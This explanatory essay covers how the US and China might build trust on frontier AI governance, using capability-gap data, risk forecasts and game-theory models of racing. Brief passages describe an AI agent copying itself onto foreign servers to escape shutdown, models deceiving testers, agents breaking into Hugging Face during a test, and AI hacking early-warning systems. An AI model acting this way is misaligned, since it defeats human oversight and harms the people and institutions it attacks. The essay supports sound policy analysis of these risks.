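# How States Build Trust and Coordinate on Governing Frontier AI

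## What states are trying to coordinate, and why trust is scarce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those about to replace them. In 2026 these are mainly large language models that write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Companies train and run them on compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Governments have begun to discuss these systems with one another because some of the dangers cross borders, and one country's mistake can harm another that has careful rules.

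People use the word "coordination" for two different things. In the narrow sense, states coordinate when they act alike because it suits everyone. For example, once a common format for air traffic messages exists, no country gains by departing from it. People also use the word for cooperation, in which each state gives up an advantage because the others do too. A joint delay in training more powerful models would be cooperation, since a government that secretly let its developers continue training them would pull ahead.

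Cooperation depends on trust far more than coordination does. Trust here means one state's estimate of the probability that another will keep to an understanding when it could gain by breaking it. Such trust doesn't require goodwill, since a government can dislike a rival intensely and still put that probability at 90 percent because the rival has kept similar promises for years.

Trust between military rivals tends to start low, partly because of the security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Qi Haotian describes this pattern in Chinese and American military AI in a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each side takes the other's new deployments as pressure and spends as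 much or more to catch up. Qi thinks the situation is worse than a security dilemma because both countries hope the technology will shift things in their favour, not merely preserve the status quo. If that is right, showing that they mean no harm, which can calm states that are only afraid of each other, will not be enough. They will also need an agreement that benefits both while they go on competing.

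### Which states matter

The United States and China host most of the developers at or near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens of companies in China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the Chinese group as technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

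The American companies have far more compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top US developers have access to roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese developers, even counting what those developers rent abroad. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

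Neither country makes all of its own hardware. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean firms produce most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and chemicals. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan build few frontier models, but a limit on compute would be hard to enforce without them. They could also lose sales from such a limit. Because China claims Taiwan and few governments recognise it as a state, Taiwan may not be able to sign an agreement that depends on its factories.

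Britain and France have some influence of their own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the French company Mistral trains general-purpose models, and the UK government runs one of the most experienced bodies for testing frontier systems.

Most other states use AI that someone else built. Many are turning to Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes the spread of Chinese AI to permissive licences and low prices, and warns that American firms could lose the power to set technical standards. Given its role, the commission will tend to focus on what America might lose. A ministry in a poorer country, by contrast, gets a capable system cheaply and needs nobody's permission to run it, but has no say in how the developer tests the next one. Such states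 have some influence as customers and as voters in international bodies, and a few host the data centres that Chinese developers rent.

### How far apart the two leaders are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

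Tests of advanced models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave results well within Epoch's range, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that Chinese model, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A separate CAISI evaluation placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

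Other figures seem to contradict this. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 percent, based on LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

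Much of the conflict comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On an unpublished test that required models to rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. CAISI also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser and scored how far each got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the marks and Mythos Preview earned 57. Because tests that every good model passes show almost no difference between them, the estimates in months are a better guide for a government deciding how much of a lead it has.

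Even those estimates are probably too low. Epoch dates models by public release, but US companies often hold their best models internally before releasing them, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The lead may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the prospect of a nine-month gap. On cyber skills, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

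A lead of about half a year makes both sides uneasy, because the leader worries that any pause will use it up and the follower worries that the leader will make it permanent. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that a rival's advantages add to the fear of losing even when they matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. If Qian is right, better measurements will not by themselves make Washington more willing to accept restraint.

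### Dangers that cross borders

Governments find misuse by non-state groups the easiest danger to oppose together. A criminal gang could download a model developed in one country and use it to break into a hospital's network in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI was well below the newest frontier models. The model nonetheless completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, as TechInformed reported, and Moonshot later released the weights. The result shows that a gang could already hand over much of the work of an attack, but not that the model could defeat a well-defended company, because the testers had made the network deliberately vulnerable and given the model initial access.

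Accidents involve no hostile intent. Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid acts on a faulty sensor reading and cuts the supply to a neighbouring country. The operators can switch the system off and repair the fault, but the neighbour has already lost power and may not know why.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An AI agent told to keep a service running might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries, and no single government could then shut down every copy.

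Military escalation is the danger closest to ordinary rivalry. During a naval standoff, software might misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack, leaving commanders only minutes to decide whether the warning is right. Qi also describes a slower mechanism, in which AI-assisted reconnaissance lets the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side may come to fear that it must use its weapons early or lose them.

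These dangers can overlap. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre behind the collection, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as systems become more autonomous and opaque. A neighbour already expecting a war might interpret the grid failure in the example above as an attack.

The issues also differ in how much they divide Washington and Beijing. Neither government gains when a gang acquires a powerful hacking tool, but each hopes to gain from military AI. Sun Chenghao, also writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, therefore advises the two governments to build on military principles they already share and to look for practical cooperation in less sensitive areas.

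### From talking to verified limits

The commitments that states might make to one another form a rough ladder.

1. Talking. Officials meet and explain what worries them. This costs little beyond time and some political embarrassment.
2. Warning. One government tells another about a serious AI event through an incident channel, an agreed line and procedure for the purpose. The warning reveals that something has gone wrong and perhaps where the sender is weak.
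3. Sharing information. Governments exchange test results, methods or research on safety. Some of this could help the other side build better systems or attack existing ones.
4. Shared standards. Each government has its developers meet the same requirements, such as testing for certain dangerous abilities before release. Developers that comply lose time to any that do not.
5. Verified limits. States accept a ceiling, for example on the compute that goes into a single model, and allow checks by means that do not depend on their word. A state that kept to the ceiling while its rival cheated could fall badly behind.

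Each step requires more trust because the possible loss grows relative to the gain. Suppose a state gains *G* if the other side keeps an understanding and loses *L* if the other side breaks it. If *p* is the state's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the other side keeping the understanding, the expected result is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is about 9 percent if *L* is a tenth of *G*, as it might be for an incident channel, and 75 percent if *L* is three times *G*, as it might be for a compute limit. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out each state's own temptation to cheat, which belongs to the game theory of racing.

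Verification raises *p*, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat, and it lowers *L*, because the victim finds out early and can stop complying. But inspection also requires some trust, because the inspected state has to believe that the inspectors will not steal its secrets.

States do not always take these steps in order. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control, a shared standard without inspections. Presumably neither government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use them. The agreement was closer to coordination than to cooperation, as defined above, which may be why it needed so little trust.

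### Why AI is hard to agree on

Most nuclear arms control dealt with weapons that governments owned, but private companies build frontier AI. A government that signs an AI agreement is therefore making promises on behalf of firms whose work it may not fully know. These firms are also disclosing less to outsiders. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their models or datasets. An honest government could break an agreement because a company had not told it something, so states deciding whether to trust each other also have to judge how well each government controls its industry.

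Civilian and military uses also overlap. A model that finds errors in a factory's software can look for errors in an enemy's software, using the same chips. In testimony to the US Congress, Chan describes Chinese national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and education, alongside long-standing efforts by the military and security agencies to use it for defence and attack. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would learn little about whether their use was civilian or military. Neither country could easily give up the military uses while keeping the civilian ones. Sun regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic.

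Software is also easy to copy. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

Developers can also copy abilities without obtaining the model itself, through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close roughly half of that lead. There is little evidence behind this estimate, but the dispute over distillation is already damaging trust. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world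 debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xiao objects that Washington increasingly treats AI as a race to win, and presents export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as matters of national security. Each complaint gives the other side a reason to lower its estimate of *p*.

Finally, AI capabilities change within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score would rise by 28 points during a two-year negotiation, more than three times the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If negotiators based a limit on what current models can do, they would have to keep revising it, and every revision would give each side another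 chance to ask for better terms.

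## Is advanced AI a graver threat than conventional war between states?

States would have a stronger reason to accept the burdens of an AI agreement if it averted a danger worse than the wars they already prepare for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in effect ranked AI above war as a security issue when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. He called the governance of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

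Conventional war means fighting without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Someone who calls advanced AI a graver threat may mean that the worst AI outcome would be worse than the worst conventional war (severity), that an AI catastrophe is likelier than a war of similar size (probability), or that governments should spend their next hour of diplomacy on AI rather than on preventing a war (priority). One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A supervolcano could kill more people than any war in history, but no government gives supervolcanoes priority over military threats, because such eruptions are very rare and nobody knows how to stop one.

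### Why AI could be worse

The Second World War killed perhaps 75 million people, about 3 percent of the world's population, but within a generation West Germany and Japan had two of the world's largest economies. In the worst AI scenarios, nobody would survive to rebuild. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an out-of-control system that treats people as obstacles and uses robots to make and spread new pathogens. He doesn't think current systems could do this, and for the next year or two he worries more about people misusing AI. An AI catastrophe could also be permanent without killing everyone, if the survivors never regained control of their own affairs.

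States start wars expecting to gain something, and sometimes they do, but no state would gain from an AI system that nobody controlled. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, told the Security Council that it faced a threat that none of its members would choose and "none can contain alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

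Deterrence would also fail against an AI system that people had lost control of. It works by threatening something the opponent values, such as its territory, army or leaders' lives. An AI system running as thousands of copies on rented servers has no capital to bomb and no government that could sign a ceasefire. Before people lose control, governments can threaten or bargain with the companies that own the data centres, and police can arrest a criminal gang that misuses AI as they would any other gang.

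Finally, satellites can see an invading army gather at a border, but a dangerous AI ability could appear during a training run that no outsider can observe. Forecasters disagree about how much warning there would be. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, with AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected events like that to frighten governments into acting before anything much larger happened.

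### Who believes it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement puts AI level with nuclear war but doesn't mention conventional war, so someone who signed it could still think a war over Taiwan was more urgent.

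Scientists and company heads have since given stronger warnings. Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Bengio said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, as reported in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hinton's earlier estimate was 10 to 20 percent over 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

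These people are prominent and worried, so a survey of their colleagues is a better guide to opinion in the field. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or something comparably bad was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was 15 to 20 percent. The gap implies that a minority gave very high estimates.

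Sceptics point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public, and that frightening warnings make their products sound powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit some of the people above well. Hinton left Google over his fears. Bengio criticised the companies, telling the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and blaming their choices for it.

### Objections and replies

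The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded roughly 160,000 deaths in organised violence in 2024, close to half of them in Russia's war in Ukraine. No deaths have been recorded from AI systems escaping human control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does great harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Measurements can't settle in the same way whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

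A risk that may be zero still has an expected value. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that misaligned AI cannot cause a catastrophe at all, and that if it can, the chance of one is 10 percent. That person should act on a figure of 5 percent. Uncertainty about whether the risk exists does make research valuable, because research could move the figure to zero or to 10 percent, but it would have to finish before anyone built the dangerous system. Forecasters have no past cases to count for an AI catastrophe or for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, but they do know that nuclear weapons exist and work.

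Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would be trusted with important tasks. An organisation would try it on minor tasks first, and a system that broke the law to fetch paperclips faster would fail those trials. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, which could let a system pass such trials, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. They may be right, but the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, the stage that is supposed to catch such behaviour.

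A different objection is that AI may do its worst damage through war. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post dismisses rogue AI as fiction and argues that "the real and present danger is a potentially catastrophic war between the two superpowers". Russell doesn't dismiss rogue AI, but in one of his scenarios an AI system starts a nuclear war by hacking into early-warning systems. That could count as an AI catastrophe or as a war. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counts such cases under every heading that applies, so its figures for AI and for war overlap.

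One way to separate the two threats is to ask what would have happened without advanced AI. If commanders would have launched their missiles anyway, the deaths should be attributed to war. If they launched only because of a false alarm from a hacked sensor, the deaths should be attributed at least partly to AI. This test doesn't always give a clear answer. War can also increase the risk from AI, since a government at war would probably deploy new systems with less testing. Preventing a war between the United States and China would therefore also reduce some of the risk from AI, so a strict choice between the two seems artificial.

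The claim also compares AI only with conventional war, but a war that starts conventional can turn nuclear. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither can be sure that a war over Taiwan would stay below the nuclear threshold. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could cause famines that killed more than 2 billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. A government deciding whether to start a conventional war has to consider the risk that it turns nuclear. As an illustration, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people would add 100 million to the expected death toll.

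Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether countries would share the losses. They argue that a country with lax rules mostly suffers the resulting accidents itself, as with nuclear power, where safety failures did local harm and no arms race developed. Each government would then have a selfish reason to be careful, and no treaty would be needed. Their argument excludes military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. The nuclear analogy is weaker than it looks, because the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and software crosses borders more easily than fallout does.

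There is also a danger in believing that AI is the graver threat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government's response to a technology extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause the harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s, for example, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it could help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that if governments treated AI as a common enemy of humanity, they would concentrate control of it in very few hands.

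This objection concerns what governments might do with a belief, which could still be true. Governments have used war as an excuse for emergency powers at least as often. Not all responses to AI score high on the Princeton pair's scale, either; they place voluntary testing before release fairly low. They prefer resilience, such as helping hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do. A state can do that without trusting anybody, which makes it attractive whichever side of the debate is right. They concede that one form of resilience, the spread of open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone built one.

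### Multiplying probability by deaths

People often compare dangers of different sizes by multiplying the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI because nobody has past cases or a precise model from which to derive the probability. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Gulf News. They are right that the results deserve little confidence, but the calculation still helps show which assumptions people disagree about.

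The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the first large attempt to collect comparable estimates. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent. Experts thought AI was a more likely cause than nuclear war (12 percent versus 8 percent), while superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely (4 percent versus about 2 percent).

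Those forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in May and June 2026, this time with two scenarios for the state of AI in 2030. In the scenario where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. The median estimates were 5 and 10 percent in the scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

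The expert survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* used a much lower threshold for nuclear war, more than 10 million deaths by 2045. Experts put the chance at 5 percent, superforecasters at 1 percent and the public at 10 percent.

Samotsvety estimated in October 2024 that there was a 23 percent chance of war killing more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. If that rate held until 2050, the chance would reach about 47 percent. Both figures include civil wars, so the chance of a war on that scale between great powers must be lower.

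The table multiplies these forecasts by assumed numbers of deaths. Ten percent of the world's population is about 820 million people.

| Danger, from 2027 to about 2050 | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict at the 2024 rate | Treated as certain | 160,000 a year | 3.8 million |
| A war as deadly as the Second World War | At most 47% | 75 million | At most 35 million |
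| Nuclear catastrophe, lowest toll | 5% | 10 million | 0.5 million |
| Nuclear catastrophe with global famine | 5% | 2 billion | 100 million |
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 1% | 820 million | 8 million |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 5% | 820 million | 41 million |

AI is a graver threat than war at its recent level, even if AI progress is slow. Whether it is graver than a world war or a nuclear war depends on the estimates used. The expected death toll in the war row is much too high because it treats every war that kills a million people in a year as another world war. If such wars killed 5 million people on average, the expected toll would fall to about 2 million, and AI would be the graver threat under both slow and rapid progress. The nuclear experts and the AI experts both gave a probability of 5 percent (the latter only for rapid progress), so the ranking of those two dangers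 depends entirely on how many people each would kill. A nuclear war without a global famine would probably rank below AI, and one with a famine would rank above it.

The estimates in the AI rows may be too low, because they assume that a catastrophe only just meets the definition. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3 percent, a quarter of their figure for AI catastrophe. If a quarter of the catastrophes in the rapid scenario killed everybody, the expected toll would rise from 41 million to about 133 million, more than the figure for the nuclear famine. People who also count the future generations who would never be born get a far larger number, and for them almost any chance of extinction outweighs every conventional war.

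The choice of forecasters can matter even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to narrow the disagreement between two groups, 22 people in all, about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, those figures would imply 1.6 billion and 10 million expected deaths respectively. Even the sceptics' figure is close to the 12 million deaths that armed conflict would cause by 2100 at its 2024 rate. Sceptics of AI risk tend to dispute the method as well as the numbers because even a tiny probability of everyone dying produces a large expected loss.

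The comparison also depends on the time horizon. If AI progress is slow, an AI catastrophe by 2030 has a probability of 0.08 percent, which implies about 660,000 expected deaths, almost exactly as many as four years of armed conflict would cause at the recent rate. An official who plans around the next election and expects slow progress would have little reason to put AI first.

MIT researchers asked 272 experts in 2026 about 24 types of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. But the study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so its figures cannot be converted into lives lost and do not belong in a table like this.

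Priority also depends on how much good extra effort would do, so expected deaths alone do not settle it. The nuclear experts estimated that the danger would fall from 5 percent to 4 if nuclear-armed states reviewed their own systems for accidental launch risks. Assuming a famine that killed 2 billion people, this would save 20 million lives in expectation. To save as many, an AI measure would have to cut the risk in the rapid scenario from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Some measure might do that, but no one has an estimate for AI as concrete as the one for launch reviews. A government could therefore believe that AI is the larger danger and still reasonably put extra effort into nuclear safety first.

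### Does a common threat unite rivals?

Some writers go further and argue that the danger itself will bring Washington and Beijing together. Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicts that the two will cooperate more deeply than ever before while they compete, because "they will have no choice". GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* says the instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, proposes joint risk assessment and coordination against malicious users. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argues in *Guardrails for the machine age* that no nation could survive an uncontrollable superintelligence, so no country's rules are enough by themselves.

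Disease offers a test of the idea, since a virus threatens rivals alike. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. From 1967 an American, Donald Henderson, led an enlarged WHO campaign that relied heavily on Soviet vaccine and American money and staff. The two countries continued the eradication effort through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, and the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

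Cooperating against smallpox was easier than reaching an AI agreement would be. Smallpox was ancient, so neither country could blame the other for it. Both had already eliminated it at home and wanted to stop paying to keep it out. The vaccine was old technology, and vaccinating a village gave no one a military advantage. Progress was also easy to check, because smallpox leaves a visible rash and health workers could go from house to house looking for it.

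Even so, cooperation did not make the Soviet Union trustworthy in general. Its military secretly developed smallpox as a weapon during the same years, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who later moved to the United States. The eradication campaign succeeded because it didn't depend on Soviet restraint in other areas.

The United States and China had also cooperated on disease control before COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. Their disease-control agencies had worked together for years after the SARS outbreak of 2003, although Washington cut its disease-control staff in China by about two-thirds shortly before the pandemic. Chinese authorities reprimanded doctors who raised the alarm in Wuhan and later withheld raw data on early cases from WHO investigators. Donald Trump spoke of the "China virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested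 that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The two countries' quarrel over whether to mention the WHO delayed a Security Council resolution on the pandemic until July 2020. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people had died by the end of 2021 than would have died in normal times.

So a common threat was not enough, even with people dying in both countries. Unlike smallpox, COVID-19 had a place of origin, so any information about it could be evidence against a government. Its vaccines were also new and scarce, and both countries used them to win influence abroad. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the governments of 2020 might have quarrelled over anything. Still, AI resembles COVID-19 in both respects. An AI accident would probably begin in an identifiable company's data centre, and a safer model may also be more useful, and so something a rival would want. Criminal misuse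 of AI is closer to smallpox, since neither government need feel accused when criminals hack a hospital.

### Why a rival can seem more frightening

Even leaders who accept that AI is dangerous may fear the other country more. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for Peace, told CBS News that the US government regards AI as risky but puts technological competition first when it thinks about China.

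Beijing's position is similar. In June Xi Jinping warned of losing control of AI, yet his government has rejected calls to slow development because, according to Wang, it considers them an American attempt to stay ahead. Amodei had given it some grounds for this view when, in proposing a slowdown, he also urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have time to be careful.

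This ordering of fears may be rational. A shared accident would leave the two countries' relative positions roughly unchanged, whereas a rival's dominance would harm only one of them, and leaders can picture that dominance from history. Suppose a president believes that a joint slowdown would cut the chance of a shared catastrophe from 5 percent to 4, but would raise the chance of the rival becoming dominant from 20 percent to 30, because the rival might cheat. She should accept the slowdown only if she considers the catastrophe more than ten times as bad as domination. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that. But if she distrusts the forecasts and thinks the slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, she should accept it only if she considers the catastrophe more than a hundred times as bad.

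More warnings about AI could change her mind about the first pair of numbers but not the second, which depends on whether the rival would keep the agreement and whether she would find out in time if it did not.

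## When rivals gain from restraint

Whether a rival would keep an agreement depends partly on what it would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. Trust is enough to solve the problem in one model but doesn't help in the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to the think tank's work in the 1950s. Police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each serves a year in prison. If both confess, each serves five years. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Whatever his partner does, a prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing. So both confess and serve five years, though each would have served only one if both had kept quiet.

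The stag hunt goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, and a hare is better than waiting for a partner who has left. Each hunter should therefore stay if he is confident enough that the other will, and otherwise leave, so both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes.

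Suppose Washington became certain that Beijing would hold back its AI developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington would still do better by racing, and restraint would make sense only if something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, Washington would do better by holding back its own developers too.

People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay that disputes this, summarises their reasoning: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a state that races because its rival might do so increases the risk it is responding to.

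Some company heads describe a situation like a stag hunt, in which each player would cooperate if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as evidence that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The evidence is weak, because a company head who meant to race regardless would also have reason to give that answer.

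A single AI race may also contain both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle strategic choices, treats races to build more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards a much more powerful AI system or to restrain their developers. Let *p* now stand for the chance of a shared catastrophe if either state races, and *t* for trust, the probability a state assigns to the other restraining its developers.

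A catastrophe gives each state a payoff of −30. If a race ends without one, a state that raced alone gets 10 and the state that restrained gets −4, while two states that raced each other get 2 each. If both restrain, there is no catastrophe and each gets 6. The expected payoff for racing alone is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*. The other expected payoffs are calculated in the same way.

| Payoff to the state | Rival restrains | Rival races |
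|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 6 | −4 − 26*p* |
| State races | 10 − 40*p* | 2 − 32*p* |

Mutual restraint is stable if neither state would do better by racing while the other restrains. The payoff from restraining, 6, must therefore be at least the payoff from racing, 10 − 40*p*, which means *p* must be at least 0.10. If the rival races, racing is always better, because restraining alone leaves the state behind without lowering the risk.

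So the same table describes a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is below 0.10 and a stag hunt if it is above 0.10. At *p* = 0.05, for example, a state whose rival shows restraint expects 8 from racing and 6 from restraint, so no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile.

Above 0.10, a state should restrain if its expected payoff from restraining is at least as high as from racing:

6*t* + (1 − *t*)(−4 − 26*p*) ≥ (10 − 40*p*)*t* + (1 − *t*)(2 − 32*p*)

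Collecting the terms in *t* gives

*t* ≥ (6 − 6*p*) / (2 + 34*p*)

The more a state fears a catastrophe, the less it has to trust its rival before restraint makes sense. At *p* = 0.2 the state needs trust of at least 0.55, and at *p* = 0.3 it needs only 0.34.

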